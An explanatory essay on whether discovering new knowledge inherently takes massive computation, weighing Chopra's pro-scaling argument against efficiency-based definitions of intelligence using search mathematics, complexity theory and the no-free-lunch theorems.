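# Whether Discovering New Knowledge Inherently Takes Massive Computation

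## The claim, the opposing claim, and four meanings of "expensive"

People who build and study artificial intelligence disagree about how much computation it takes to discover something nobody yet knows, such as a proof of an open conjecture or a drug that works. Some hold that new knowledge comes only from enormous amounts of trial and error, so anyone working at the frontier will always want more computing power than they have. Others hold that intelligence consists largely in avoiding trial and error, and they point to breakthroughs that took very little computation. The question also arises in the history of science and in economics, where researchers ask whether ideas are getting harder to find. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other, because "expensive" can mean at least four things in this debate.

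### A small search

The crudest way to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 7,387 is to divide it by 2, then by 3, then by 4, and so on until a division leaves no remainder. That happens at 83, on the 82nd attempt (7,387 is 83 × 89). This procedure is a *search* because it generates possible answers and tests them until one passes. Each number tried is a *candidate*, and the division that tests it is the *verifier*. In research, the verifier may be a program that checks proofs, a simulation or a laboratory test, and some verifiers require far more resources than others.

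A *prior* is what the searcher already knows or assumes, and it determines which candidates to try first. It can remove nearly all of a search, but only if it suits the problem. Someone who knows that only prime numbers need testing gets to 83 on the 23rd attempt. Someone who guesses that the two factors are close together can do better still, by looking for a square number that exceeds 7,387 by another square. The first square above 7,387 is 86², or 7,396, which is 9 too many, and 9 is 3². The factors are therefore 86 − 3 and 86 + 3, found in one attempt. For 7,377, which is 3 × 2,459, the same method needs 1,146 attempts, while plain division needs two.

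Somebody also had to draw up the list of primes before anyone looked at 7,387, and that list can be reused for every later number. AI researchers make a similar distinction between *training compute*, which is used once to build a model, and *inference compute*, which is used each time the finished model runs on a problem. Both are measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Spreading one-off computation, such as training, over everything the model later does is called amortisation.

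### Chopra's argument for massive search

Paras Chopra, who runs the AI research lab Lossfunk, argues for massive search in *Why frontier labs are scaling-pilled* (2026). Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, and "scaling-pilled" is slang for convinced that more computation, more data and larger models will keep producing more capable systems.

Chopra defines general intelligence as the ability to solve any problem that a person or a group of people can solve, including obscure ones. Solving a problem takes insight into its domain, and gaining that insight takes computation, whatever its source. For example, programmers once wrote human chess knowledge into chess engines. The programmers didn't have to discover that knowledge themselves, but people had spent long hours at the board acquiring it, and Chopra counts those hours as computation done by a brain.

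Even if everyone alive worked on one problem, there would be only about 8 billion brains, and their findings would have to be combined, whereas a company can order more chips. Chopra grants that people notice better and more general patterns than brute-force search does, but he thinks the greater quantity of computation outweighs that advantage. Adding computation is also more predictable. A lab can plan around a million processors, while waiting for an Einstein to find a better algorithm is a gamble that investors don't like to fund.

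Chopra next argues that although fundamental physics determines everything in principle, in practice nobody derives the benzene ring from quantum mechanics without organic chemistry, or predicts shoppers' behavior from cell biology. Each level of description has regularities that somebody has to find separately, and there is always another link between fields or a more efficient way to do a known thing. He concludes that the patterns will never run out, so training a frontier model can always absorb more computation. He describes asking for a cheap frontier model as asking to "min a max", because a rival with more computation can always solve a wider range of problems.

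He limits the claim to discovery. Finding frontier knowledge takes massive search, but learning it afterwards is fairly efficient. Quantum mechanics took many geniuses to develop, and high-school students now learn the basics. Similarly, a lab with access to somebody else's frontier model can aim to approximate it with relatively little computation.

The rest of the essay is mostly about what extra computation makes possible. More passes over the same data can reveal patterns that one pass missed. More inference compute can solve harder problems. Chopra cites a price of $25,000 for a single task in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a system has to work out for itself. Computation can also be used to search for better learning algorithms, which make all later computation more productive.

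An endless supply of patterns does not imply an endless need for computation. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) lists conditions that must hold for a larger model to learn more, including that the data contain an almost continuous range of harder and rarer features. If the data are too complex for the model to get any signal from them, extra computation is wasted. A world with endless patterns could still have such jumps in difficulty. Even where difficulty rises smoothly, the endless supply of patterns does not determine how much computation it takes to find each one.

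### What Chopra takes from Sutton

Chopra opens by quoting Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the best-known argument for computation. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation beat methods with human knowledge built in. The chess machine that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go some 20 years later, combined with learning by self-play, and Sutton finds the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. His explanation is that computation gets exponentially cheaper, so over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, a method that can use more of it overtakes a method that can't.

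The idea is older than Sutton's essay. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie traces it to Hans Moravec's 1976 essay "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence". He also recalls that in 2021 the models he had carefully designed at Oxford lost to a simple system trained with far more compute.

Sutton's argument isn't enough to support Chopra's claim, though. Sutton compares two ways of building AI systems. He doesn't estimate what a discovery costs, and his argument, which depends on computation becoming cheap, would still hold if every discovery cost a few dollars. He also doesn't reject all priors. A system that learns from self-play acquires its own, and the priors that lose in his examples are the ones researchers put in by hand. A February 2026 essay on Econlib, an economics website, accepts the record Sutton describes but objects that the efficiency of scaling still depends on human insight into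 how to structure the systems. Sutton's view leaves room for that, since he wants people to build methods that make discoveries instead of building in the discoveries themselves.

### The concession and the crux

Late in his essay, Chopra concedes that the basic argument for scale is trivial, since anyone with infinite computation could solve problems by brute force. He writes that the real question is efficiency, meaning how much intelligence each dollar of scale buys. He attributes efficiency to priors. An expert with decades of experience needs only a few steps, and a baby can recognise dogs after seeing only a few because evolution had already run an immense search.

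On this view, every discovery takes more computation than it appears to, because earlier computation produced the prior it relies on. That is true, even of the list of primes, but how much of the earlier computation to count toward any one discovery depends on the accounting method. If a model costs $100 million to train, dividing that among a billion uses adds ten cents to each, while dividing it among only ten worthwhile discoveries adds $10 million to each. If all of human evolution counts toward every discovery, then all discoveries are expensive and the claim no longer distinguishes a hard one from an easy one.

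Chopra also responds to people who would rather improve efficiency than scale. He argues that efficiency is easy to measure, so labs can also use scale to search for algorithms that learn more from each FLOP or example. He takes a three- to fourfold yearly drop in the cost of inference as a sign that models already contain better priors.

He says the crux is "if there are valuable domains that resist verification". Where good answers are easy to check, he argues, scale will matter much more than cleverness, because a lab can generate more attempts. He thinks this approach could produce even a conceptual leap like general relativity. A system might generate candidate theories inside a simulated world and be rewarded for those that compress the observations into a shorter description, including anomalies, as Einstein's theory did with the drift of Mercury's orbit.

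Being able to check an answer quickly doesn't by itself make it quick to find. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes and confirm the product in an instant, but recovering the primes from the product by trial division would take longer than the age of the universe. The number of candidates matters as much as the computation needed to test each one, and that number depends on the prior.

### The opposing claim

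Chopra mentions that Sibesh, who gave feedback on an early draft, posted a response on his own blog. The opposing view has many other advocates. It holds that the goal of intelligence is to do more with less, so if two systems reach the same result, the one that needed fewer attempts, less data or less computation is more intelligent. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives the standard example: a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars have logged millions of hours and were still working up to highways and snow. Several prominent researchers have based their careers on some version of this idea. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying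 that scaling language models will not by itself produce human-level AI. It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks an age of scaling has given way to an age of research.

The driving example measures *sample efficiency*, how little experience a learner needs, rather than *compute efficiency*, how little computation a system needs. A learner can often manage with less data if it uses more computation on each example, which is one of Chopra's own arguments for scale. So the teenager is weaker evidence about how much computation discovery needs than it first appears. The opposing camp doesn't propose giving up large computers, either. Sutskever describes a return to research "with big computers".

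### Four meanings of "expensive"

"Discovery is expensive" may mean that every piece of frontier knowledge takes a massive amount of computation. This *large bill* reading is the boldest of the four and the easiest to test. If it is meant as a rule without exceptions, a single discovery made with little computation refutes it, provided that the total includes the failed attempts and a fair share of the training as well as the successful run. Relevant evidence includes the reconstructed costs of past breakthroughs and the reported costs of the open mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026. Anyone who defends this reading also has to say how much computation counts as massive.

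On the *steep cost* reading, the claim is that each further step in difficulty multiplies the computation required, however much the first step took. The scaling laws of AI, which are curves fitted to the performance of models trained with different amounts of computation, follow this pattern. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* explains that progress along them looks smooth because the charts put computation on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right is a multiplication. A comment on *davidmanheim s shortform*, a web forum thread, extends this idea, arguing that in exponentially large spaces, such as the possible designs for a virus, intelligence adds less and less to the search for ever rarer solutions. The comment offers an argument rather than a measurement, and the factoring example shows how much depends on whether the space has a structure that a prior can exploit.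 A single discovery made with little computation doesn't refute the steep cost reading, because easy problems take little computation even on a steep curve. Testing it requires a series of results, either on the same kind of problem at rising difficulty or from the same system with increasing amounts of computation.

A third possible meaning is the *discovery gap*, on which finding a result for the first time takes far more computation than learning or reproducing it later. The crude search for the factors of 7,387 took 82 divisions, and a reader who already has the answer can confirm it with one multiplication. The gap is large even though both computations are trivial, so this reading doesn't require discovery to take massive computation. The evidence for it consists of pairs of figures, one for first finding a result and one for getting it again later. The later figure may be lower because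 somebody already knows the answer, because chips became cheaper, or because somebody found a better method. Chopra's point about high-school students concerns only the first of these reasons.

On the last reading, the *race* reading, whoever has more computation gets further than whoever has less, so nobody at the frontier ever has enough. This can be true even if the large bill reading is false. If there were an unlimited supply of useful open problems that each cost $10 to solve, a lab with $1,000 would solve 100 of them and a lab with $1 million would solve 100,000. The richer lab would always win and both labs would spend everything they had, but no discovery would cost more than $10. The large bill reading can also be true when the race reading is false. A complete table of perfect play for chess endgames with a given number of pieces takes a great deal of computation to build, but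 once it is finished, a rival with twice as many computers can't add anything to it.

Something close to the $10 world has already occurred in scientific computing. The Exascale Computing Project developed software for the largest supercomputers, and its teams made some programs 60 or more times faster, beyond the gains from better hardware. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a post on John D. Cook's website about whether cheaper AI models will reduce demand for chips, the teams used the speed to run much larger problems instead of running the old ones on older machines. Demand for computation therefore stayed the same even though each result became cheaper.

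Total spending by the leading labs is therefore poor evidence for the large bill, although people often cite it that way. It is evidence about the race, but only about what the labs expect to gain. Better evidence would come from comparing rivals that use similar methods on different budgets, or from tracking one lab's performance as its budget grows. A race can also end because customers stop caring about further improvement. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, recalls that in the 1960s, after years of steady gains in speed, Boeing's main project was a supersonic airliner and the 747 came second. Passengers today still cross oceans at about the speed of a 747.

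Chopra's essay shifts between these meanings. His point about rivals concerns the race, his high-school students illustrate the discovery gap, and the phrase "massive search" suggests the large bill. But an endless supply of patterns doesn't establish a large bill, just as an endless supply of $10 problems wouldn't.

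## What the mathematics of search says about cost

If every guess has the same probability *p* of passing a test, a searcher needs 1/*p* guesses on average. A fair die shows a six with probability 1/6, so getting a six takes six throws on average. The average computation needed to find an answer is therefore the computation needed to make and test one guess, divided by *p*. A searcher can reduce it by using less computation per guess or by making guesses that are more likely to pass.

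Correct information makes each guess more likely to be right. One *bit* of information is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. It rules out half the candidates, which doubles *p* and halves the computation needed. Ten bits reduce the computation about a thousandfold, and 20 bits about a millionfold.

The rule assumes independent guesses. A searcher who keeps a list of failed candidates can do up to twice as well, while one who makes the same mistake every time may never succeed. Experiments are needed to determine how closely AI systems follow the rule over repeated attempts.

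### A solution with 60 choices

Suppose a solution consists of 60 yes-or-no choices, exactly one combination is right, and only complete combinations can be tested. There are 2⁶⁰ combinations, so blind guessing takes about 10¹⁸ attempts. A computer that tests a billion combinations a second would need about 36 years, and a computer a thousand times faster would need 13 days.

If a guide picks the right option 90% of the time on each choice, independently of the others, it gets all 60 right with probability 0.9⁶⁰, or about 1 in 560, so the searcher needs about 560 attempts. The guide cuts the number of attempts by a factor of 2 × 10¹⁵, even though a typical attempt still contains six mistakes.

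If each choice can be tested separately, the searcher doesn't need a guide. Blind guessing takes two guesses per choice on average, or about 120 in total.

| How often the guide is right on each choice | Complete answers tried, with one test at the end | Single choices tried, with a test after each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% (misleading) | 8 × 10²³ | 150 |
| 50% (blind) | 10¹⁸ | 120 |
| 60% | 2 × 10¹³ | 100 |
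| 90% | 560 | 67 |
| 99% | 2 | 61 |

The middle column counts complete answers, each containing 60 choices. The 90% guide needs about 33,000 single choices, still far more than a blind searcher with intermediate tests needs.

The difference grows with the length of the solution. With 120 choices, the 90% guide needs about 310,000 attempts, while the blind searcher with intermediate tests needs 240 guesses. A guide that makes mistakes greatly reduces the number of attempts, but that number still grows exponentially, so the steep cost reading can be true even of a searcher with a good prior. Intermediate tests stop the exponential growth. Both the guide and the tests matter far more here than the speed of the computer.

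*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves the same contrast for language models, which write text one token at a time. In the paper's simplest case, a model picks *n* binary tokens at random, and only one string is correct. Finding it takes an average of *n* × 2ⁿ token choices if only finished strings are tested, and 2*n* if the string is tested after every token. The lower figure requires a perfect *process verifier*, which determines whether a partial answer can still be completed correctly.

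Most checks on unfinished research are weaker than that. A proof checker can confirm every line of a partial proof without showing whether those lines lead to the theorem. So even in a field that meets Chopra's condition that good answers are easy to check, a searcher can get no help until the answer is complete.

Process verifiers learned from data make mistakes, and the mistakes accumulate. If the test in the 60-choice example accepts every right choice but also 5% of the wrong ones, only about one run in 19 ends with all 60 choices right. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, call this error amplification and observe that seemingly harmless errors in a learned verifier can make standard methods fail badly. Their algorithm sometimes backtracks, erasing part of what it has written, and it outperformed the standard methods on both artificial and real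 language tasks. An imperfect test is still useful without backtracking, since the blind searcher with the 5% error rate needs only about 2,100 single choices.

### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search procedure that needs no guidance and works on any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical introduction to the field, explains the idea with two programs. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can run both at half speed and stop when either finishes. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster program alone.

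Levin extended this to all possible programs. Because there are infinitely many, they can't all get equal shares of the computer's time, so a program *n* bits long gets a share of 2⁻ⁿ. A 3-bit program gets an eighth of the time and a 10-bit program about a thousandth. The shares add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another. Many programs run forever or print nonsense, so the procedure tests every output and ends when one passes.

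Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that Levin's search takes at most 2ⁿ × *T* if some program of *n* bits solves the problem in time *T*, including the time to check its answer. This is the 1/*p* rule again, because *n* random bits match that program with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For a 100-bit program, about as long as 12 characters of text, the multiplier 2ⁿ is roughly 10³⁰.

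Levin proved that one fixed procedure is, up to a constant factor, as fast as the best program for each problem. The factor depends on the program but not on the size of the problem instance. This result is an upper bound on the computation that search needs, so it can't show that any discovery requires massive computation. The bound is also far too high to be useful as it stands. Hutter devised a variant that also searches for proofs that programs are correct and fast. It reduces the factor to 5 but adds overheads, one of which is the same for every instance but grows exponentially with the length of the proof. He describes his bounds on these overheads as "tremendous".

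Prior knowledge reduces the multiplier. Ray Solomonoff pointed out in the 1980s that a solver with experience of related problems can describe a new program more briefly by reusing parts of old ones. If that shortens the description from 100 bits to 40, the multiplier falls from 10³⁰ to 10¹². *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a version of Levin's search that works with any prior. Each program's share of the time equals its probability under the prior, whatever its length.

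In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) apply this reasoning to language models, treating a trained model as a prior over possible lines of reasoning. They measure the computation needed to reach a solution as the number of steps in a line of reasoning, divided by the probability that the model produces it. Under this measure, lucky guesses don't reduce the computation needed. A program that guesses the first 10 of 60 binary choices and then tries every combination of the other 50 takes about a thousandth as many steps per run as a full search, but only one run in 1,024 starts with the right guesses.

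In their main theorem, Achille and Soatto prove that the greatest speed-up training data can provide on a new problem with a reliable verifier is 2^n, where n is the number of bits of information the data share with the solution. Twenty shared bits can therefore make the search up to about a million times faster. The theorem covers only inference compute, so the total also includes a share of the training compute. Achille and Soatto, like Chopra, grant that unlimited computation can solve any checkable problem by brute force. They therefore want to measure intelligence by success per unit of time or computation, which is close to the position of Chopra's opponents.

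### The no-free-lunch theorems

A prior that helps with some problems must hurt with others. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a precise version of this in 1997, in their no-free-lunch theorem for search. The theorem covers methods that look for a good value of an unknown function by evaluating one point at a time, never repeating a point. Averaged over all possible functions with equal weight, all such methods perform equally well, including random choice. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) points out that, on this average, a method that always climbs toward higher values finds the maximum no sooner than one that always descends.

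If three closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and all eight arrangements are equally likely, opening the first box gives no information about the other two. It therefore makes no difference which one the searcher opens next. The same holds for a million boxes.

Scientific problems are rarely like this. Almost all the functions the theorem averages over are random noise, with no relation between one point and its neighbours. Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that the theorem holds for a set of equally likely functions only if shuffling the values of any function in it always produces another function in the set. Shuffling the heights on a map of smooth hills produces noise, so the set of smooth landscapes fails this condition. They conclude that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy it.

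Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the uniform average as a mathematical tool and doesn't claim that the world resembles it either. How well a method performs depends on how well it fits the problems it meets, and any method that beats random search on some functions loses by as much on the others. Similarly, the trick with square numbers is fast for 7,387 and slow for 7,377. Wolpert adds that to choose a method, a searcher has to know something about how real problems differ from the uniform average, not just that they do.

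A preference for simplicity is an obvious candidate for a general prior. Everitt and colleagues tested it mathematically by giving more weight to functions that a short program can generate. Some methods then do better than others, but the expected number of evaluations still grows in proportion to the number of points. This is partly because of needle-in-a-haystack functions, which equal 0 everywhere except at one point. They are simple to describe, but a miss gives almost no information about where the needle is. With *N* equally likely positions, every strategy needs (*N* + 1)/2 evaluations on average.

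Everitt and colleagues warn against reading this result too pessimistically. The constant of proportionality can be as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for a search method whose description is 100 bits long, so the theorem allows enormous differences between methods. But it does show that simplicity alone doesn't make an answer easy to find. The difficulty also depends on whether failed attempts give any information. A molecule that binds weakly to its target gives a chemist something to improve, so many drug searches are easier than a needle-in-a-haystack search.

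### Finding and checking

The P versus NP question concerns the difference in difficulty between finding an answer and checking one. A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the question is whether the two classes are the same. Most computer scientists expect they aren't. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP.

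Botta and colleagues use the example of the knapsack problem, where the task is to choose weights from a list so that they add up to exactly a given target. With 60 weights this is another 60-choice problem, since each weight is either in or out. Checking an answer takes one sum, but finding an answer is NP-hard. A perfect process verifier would find a solution with at most 120 intermediate tests, so if P and NP differ, no process verifier for the knapsack problem can be both perfect and fast in every case. Adding a perfect verifier would therefore move the heavy computation from the search into the tests.

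Looking for a mathematical proof has the same form, because a computer can check a formal proof in time polynomial in its length. If P equalled NP, a computer could find a proof of any provable statement in time polynomial in the length of the statement's shortest proof. That might still be impractical, because a running time that grows as the hundredth power of the length is also polynomial.

If P and NP differ, no method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. This limit concerns the worst cases as problems grow, and it doesn't determine how much computation any single instance takes. If none of the 60 weights exceeds 1,000, for example, their total is at most 60,000, and a computer can build a table of every reachable total in about 4 million steps. Even with much larger weights, it can list about a billion sums for each half of the weights and look for a pair that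 hits the target. Both methods take far fewer than 10¹⁸ attempts. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that a particular instance may have a regularity somebody can exploit, or that solving it may be avoidable. An open conjecture is also a single instance, so its membership in a hard class doesn't determine how much computation it will take to settle.

### Complexity as a limit on AI

Several critics have nevertheless used complexity theory to argue that AI can't advance very far or very fast. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. He argued partly that even exponential growth in computing power can't keep up with algorithms whose required computation grows faster still.

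The writer Ramez Naam made a similar argument with numbers. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design one only about 1.4 times as intelligent as those designers, or about 70% of its own level.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes Naam and reconstructs the argument as follows. Most tasks that require intelligence belong to hard classes such as NP-hard and are feasible only at small sizes. The best AI will therefore handle problems only slightly larger than people can, so the rewards and long-term effects will be only slightly greater too. Gwern thinks each step is doubtful or false. Gwern also objects to Naam's figure because an AI could copy itself, which already gives 100% of its own level, and because Naam assumes a fixed amount of computation. However, the essay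 is about the power of AI in general, and some of its replies work less well for discovery than for routine tasks.

A logistics company rarely needs the shortest possible route. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is NP-hard, but Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the optimum by 2007. Approximation also works for discovering designs, because a catalyst slightly worse than the best one is still useful, but it fails for proofs, since a proof with one false step may establish nothing. Walsh grants that approximate methods often work in practice, but he expects that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some problems approximately.

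**Average cases.** Many methods that are very slow in the worst case are fast on the inputs people have in practice. Gwern mentions programs that solve planning problems with more than a million variables, although the underlying problem is NP-hard. Open research problems aren't an average sample, because earlier researchers have already solved many of those that yield to known methods. But a researcher can abandon a problem that proves too hard and try another, unlike a delivery company, which has to deliver the parcels it has. This argument from average cases is therefore stronger for the number of discoveries a lab can make than for any discovery it names in advance.

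Complexity theory ignores constant factors in running time, but Gwern notes that good code and specialised chips can speed up a program by several orders of magnitude. If running time grows with the square of a problem's size, a thousandfold speed-up lets a computer handle problems about 32 times larger, which helps greatly with many routine tasks. In a blind search, it adds only 10 yes-or-no choices to the 60, and a million copies of an AI searching in parallel add only 20. With the 90% guide, however, the same speed-up adds about 65 choices, more than doubling the length of the solutions within reach. Extra computation therefore helps a searcher more when it has a good prior, which supports a weaker form of Chopra's case for scale.

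**Changing the problem.** A warehouse can put barcodes on the floor so that its robots don't need human vision. Researchers trying to meet a need can also change the problem. For example, chemists looking for a treatment can switch to a different target in the body. This is harder when the goal is to settle a particular conjecture, but mathematicians can still restate the problem so that the search becomes smaller, as the trick with square numbers does. Changing the problem may be the most important of the replies for discovery, but somebody has to find the restatement, which may itself take a long search.

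Small advantages can bring large returns. Gwern estimates that the best chess program of 2016 would have beaten Magnus Carlsen at his peak in about 94% of single games and 99.8% of five-game matches. A small lead can also be decisive in research, because the first lab to get a result may take the patent or the credit. This supports the race reading but has no bearing on how much computation the result requires. Small advantages can also compound if each discovery improves the prior for the next one. Whether that makes up for the growing difficulty of the remaining problems depends on research productivity and can't be determined from complexity theory.

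A problem's complexity class is some evidence of its difficulty, so Gwern's conclusion that complexity classes offer little guidance about what people or AI systems can do seems too strong. For example, sorting a list takes few steps in theory and is easy in practice, while simulating large quantum systems exactly is hard in both. But the computation typically needed for an approximate answer is usually better evidence than the computation needed for an exact answer in the worst case.

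A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* suggests that the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations is a soft limit on intelligence, because even clever methods eventually rely on trying things. The reply is that people design engines and processors, which blind trial and error might never produce, though some ciphers will probably resist even a superintelligence. Engineers can test a piston or an adding circuit before building the rest of the machine, but cryptographers design ciphers so that a nearly correct key reveals nothing.

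## The argument that intelligence means needing less search

In the 60-choice example, a guide that is right 90% of the time removes nearly all of the search. People who think intelligence means doing more with less would call that reduction intelligence. Several researchers have tried to define intelligence this way, but they disagree about what an intelligent system should need less of, and the best-known definition leaves out computation.

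### Chollet's formula

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to the usual practice of testing AI systems by their skill at a task such as chess. Developers can raise that skill as much as they like by building in more knowledge or supplying more training data. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game, so their skill is good evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill is weaker evidence, because the programmers may have done the learning.

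Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is its average score over a chosen range of tasks.

Chollet measures priors, experience and generalisation difficulty against the shortest program that does the task well enough. *Priors* are the share of that program's information that the system has before training. *Experience* is the new, relevant information the system receives during training. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the program's information that is still missing given both the system's priors and the simplest behaviour that would have worked in training. If that behaviour also works in the test, the difficulty is zero, so a system gets no credit for memorising.

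Suppose that complete instructions for playing a card game well contain 100 units of information. Ana starts with 10 units, gains 70 from practice and has to work out the last 20 herself. Ben has played similar games and starts with 70. He needs only 10 more from practice, but he has to hear them five times before he learns them, so they count as 50. He also works out the last 20 himself. They end up equally good. If the value and skill terms are both 1, Ana scores 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, and Ben scores 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.17. Ana counts as more intelligent, even though Ben gained less from practice, because he started with 60 more units than she did.

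Neither score depends on how long Ana and Ben spend thinking. Ana could run through a trillion strategies between games and still score 0.25. Chollet lists efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions to the formula, but he considers efficiency in using information the most useful kind for AI research at present. A system could therefore score highly by running an enormous search on very little data, and Chopra could accept the whole definition without giving up his claim about discovery.

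Chollet doesn't present his definition of intelligence as the only true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

### Definitions that count resources

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". His online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains that scarcity belongs in the definition because a real system has finite hardware, can't control what happens around it, and may get a new goal with a deadline at any moment. Wang thinks that once people have an algorithm for a problem and a computer that can run it, solving the problem takes only computation. On his definition, finding a result for the first time requires intelligence but repeating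 it doesn't, which fits the discovery gap reading. But he treats scarcity as a condition of intelligence and gives no way to measure how much a system saves.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they think the definition should leave out resources. Wang quotes their example of a rat with human-level abilities, which nobody would call more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. Wang replies that systems with limited resources differ fundamentally from systems with unlimited ones, and don't necessarily come to resemble them as their resources grow. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, also suggests giving success at tasks slightly more weight. Legg and Hutter seem right about ordinary usage, although anyone with limited resources would still prefer the more efficient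 of two equally capable systems.

In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence by dividing a system's optimisation power by the resources it uses, or by the earlier optimisation that went into making it. Optimisation power measures how rare the result is. If only one in 2⁴⁰ possible outcomes is at least as good, reaching it takes 40 bits of optimisation.

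In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky admits that the division is "handwaving". He imagines one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion floating-point operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get the same score, but they may not be equally well designed. If a blind guess takes one operation, then by the 1/*p* rule, blind guessing needs about a trillion operations to reach 40 bits, so the 40-bit mind is no more efficient than blind guessing. Reaching 80 bits that way would take about 10²⁴ operations, so the 80-bit mind is about 600 billion times more efficient than blind guessing.

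The economist Robin Hanson had objected that the division made little sense. He wanted instead a production function, which describes how a system's output changes as each of its inputs changes. Yudkowsky settles for a ranking, in which the more intelligent system is the one that does better with the same resources. He ranks human engineers above natural selection because he expects that, with as many billions of years and as many experiments, they would have produced far better designs. The ranking doesn't settle whether to count the resources that went into making the engineers.

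### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that a deep discovery could require very little data. In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140, and the stars begin to flicker, one star a second, with each flicker carrying one bit. After about a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. They work out that the bits form a picture, perhaps of a world with five dimensions of space. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and by the third, physicists have a good theory of how objects in that world move.

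Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam feed would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, replied in 2023 that the frames don't contain the necessary information. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on each of them billions of times harder. On film they fall side by side without moving together, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. A camera on an accelerating spaceship would record the same thing. To measure the attraction between two masses, Henry Cavendish had to build a torsion balance, use a ball weighing 160 kg and shield the apparatus from air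 currents. titotal also shows readers a picture of an apple and one of some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics whose code includes neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

This convincingly answers the claim that a superintelligence would *infer* general relativity from the frames. Yudkowsky's wording also allows a weaker reading, in which the theory is only one candidate among many, but listing a theory is much easier than having grounds to believe it. A more modest claim is still defensible. titotal grants that a few frames could reveal constant acceleration, and *SEQ RERUN: That Alien Message*, a later summary of the story, puts the achievement at about the level of Galileo's account of gravity.

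Even when data contain the answer, finding it may take enormous computation. If a law of nature can be written as a 100-bit program, about 100 well-chosen bits of data are enough to single it out from all programs of that length. But a searcher without a prior would still have to test around 10³⁰ programs against those bits. Each extra bit in the law requires about one more bit of data but doubles the number of programs to test. The product of two 300-digit primes is a clearer example, because it completely determines the primes and no further data would help find them.

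Yudkowsky is open about the amount of computation involved. He asks readers to picture the theoretical limit by imagining infinite computing power and a simulation of every possible universe with simple physics. Even in the story, the inhabitants of a very clever planet devote almost all their brainpower to half a megabyte of data, with ten years to think between pictures. The story combines very little data with a huge amount of computation, so Chopra could use it to illustrate his own view.

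### Trading data for computation

Extra computation can sometimes replace missing data. *Why frontier labs are scaling-pilled* gives the example of quantum mechanics, which physicists developed partly by finding a common explanation for observations they already had, such as the light that hot objects and atoms give off. Chopra also cites *grokking*, in which a neural network keeps training on the same examples long after it seems to have learned them, until its accuracy on unseen examples climbs to 100%. He attributes this to the network replacing a collection of shortcuts with an exact algorithm.

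Extra data can also save computation, as the intermediate test results do in the 60-choice problem. Counting computation as well can therefore reverse a ranking based on data alone.

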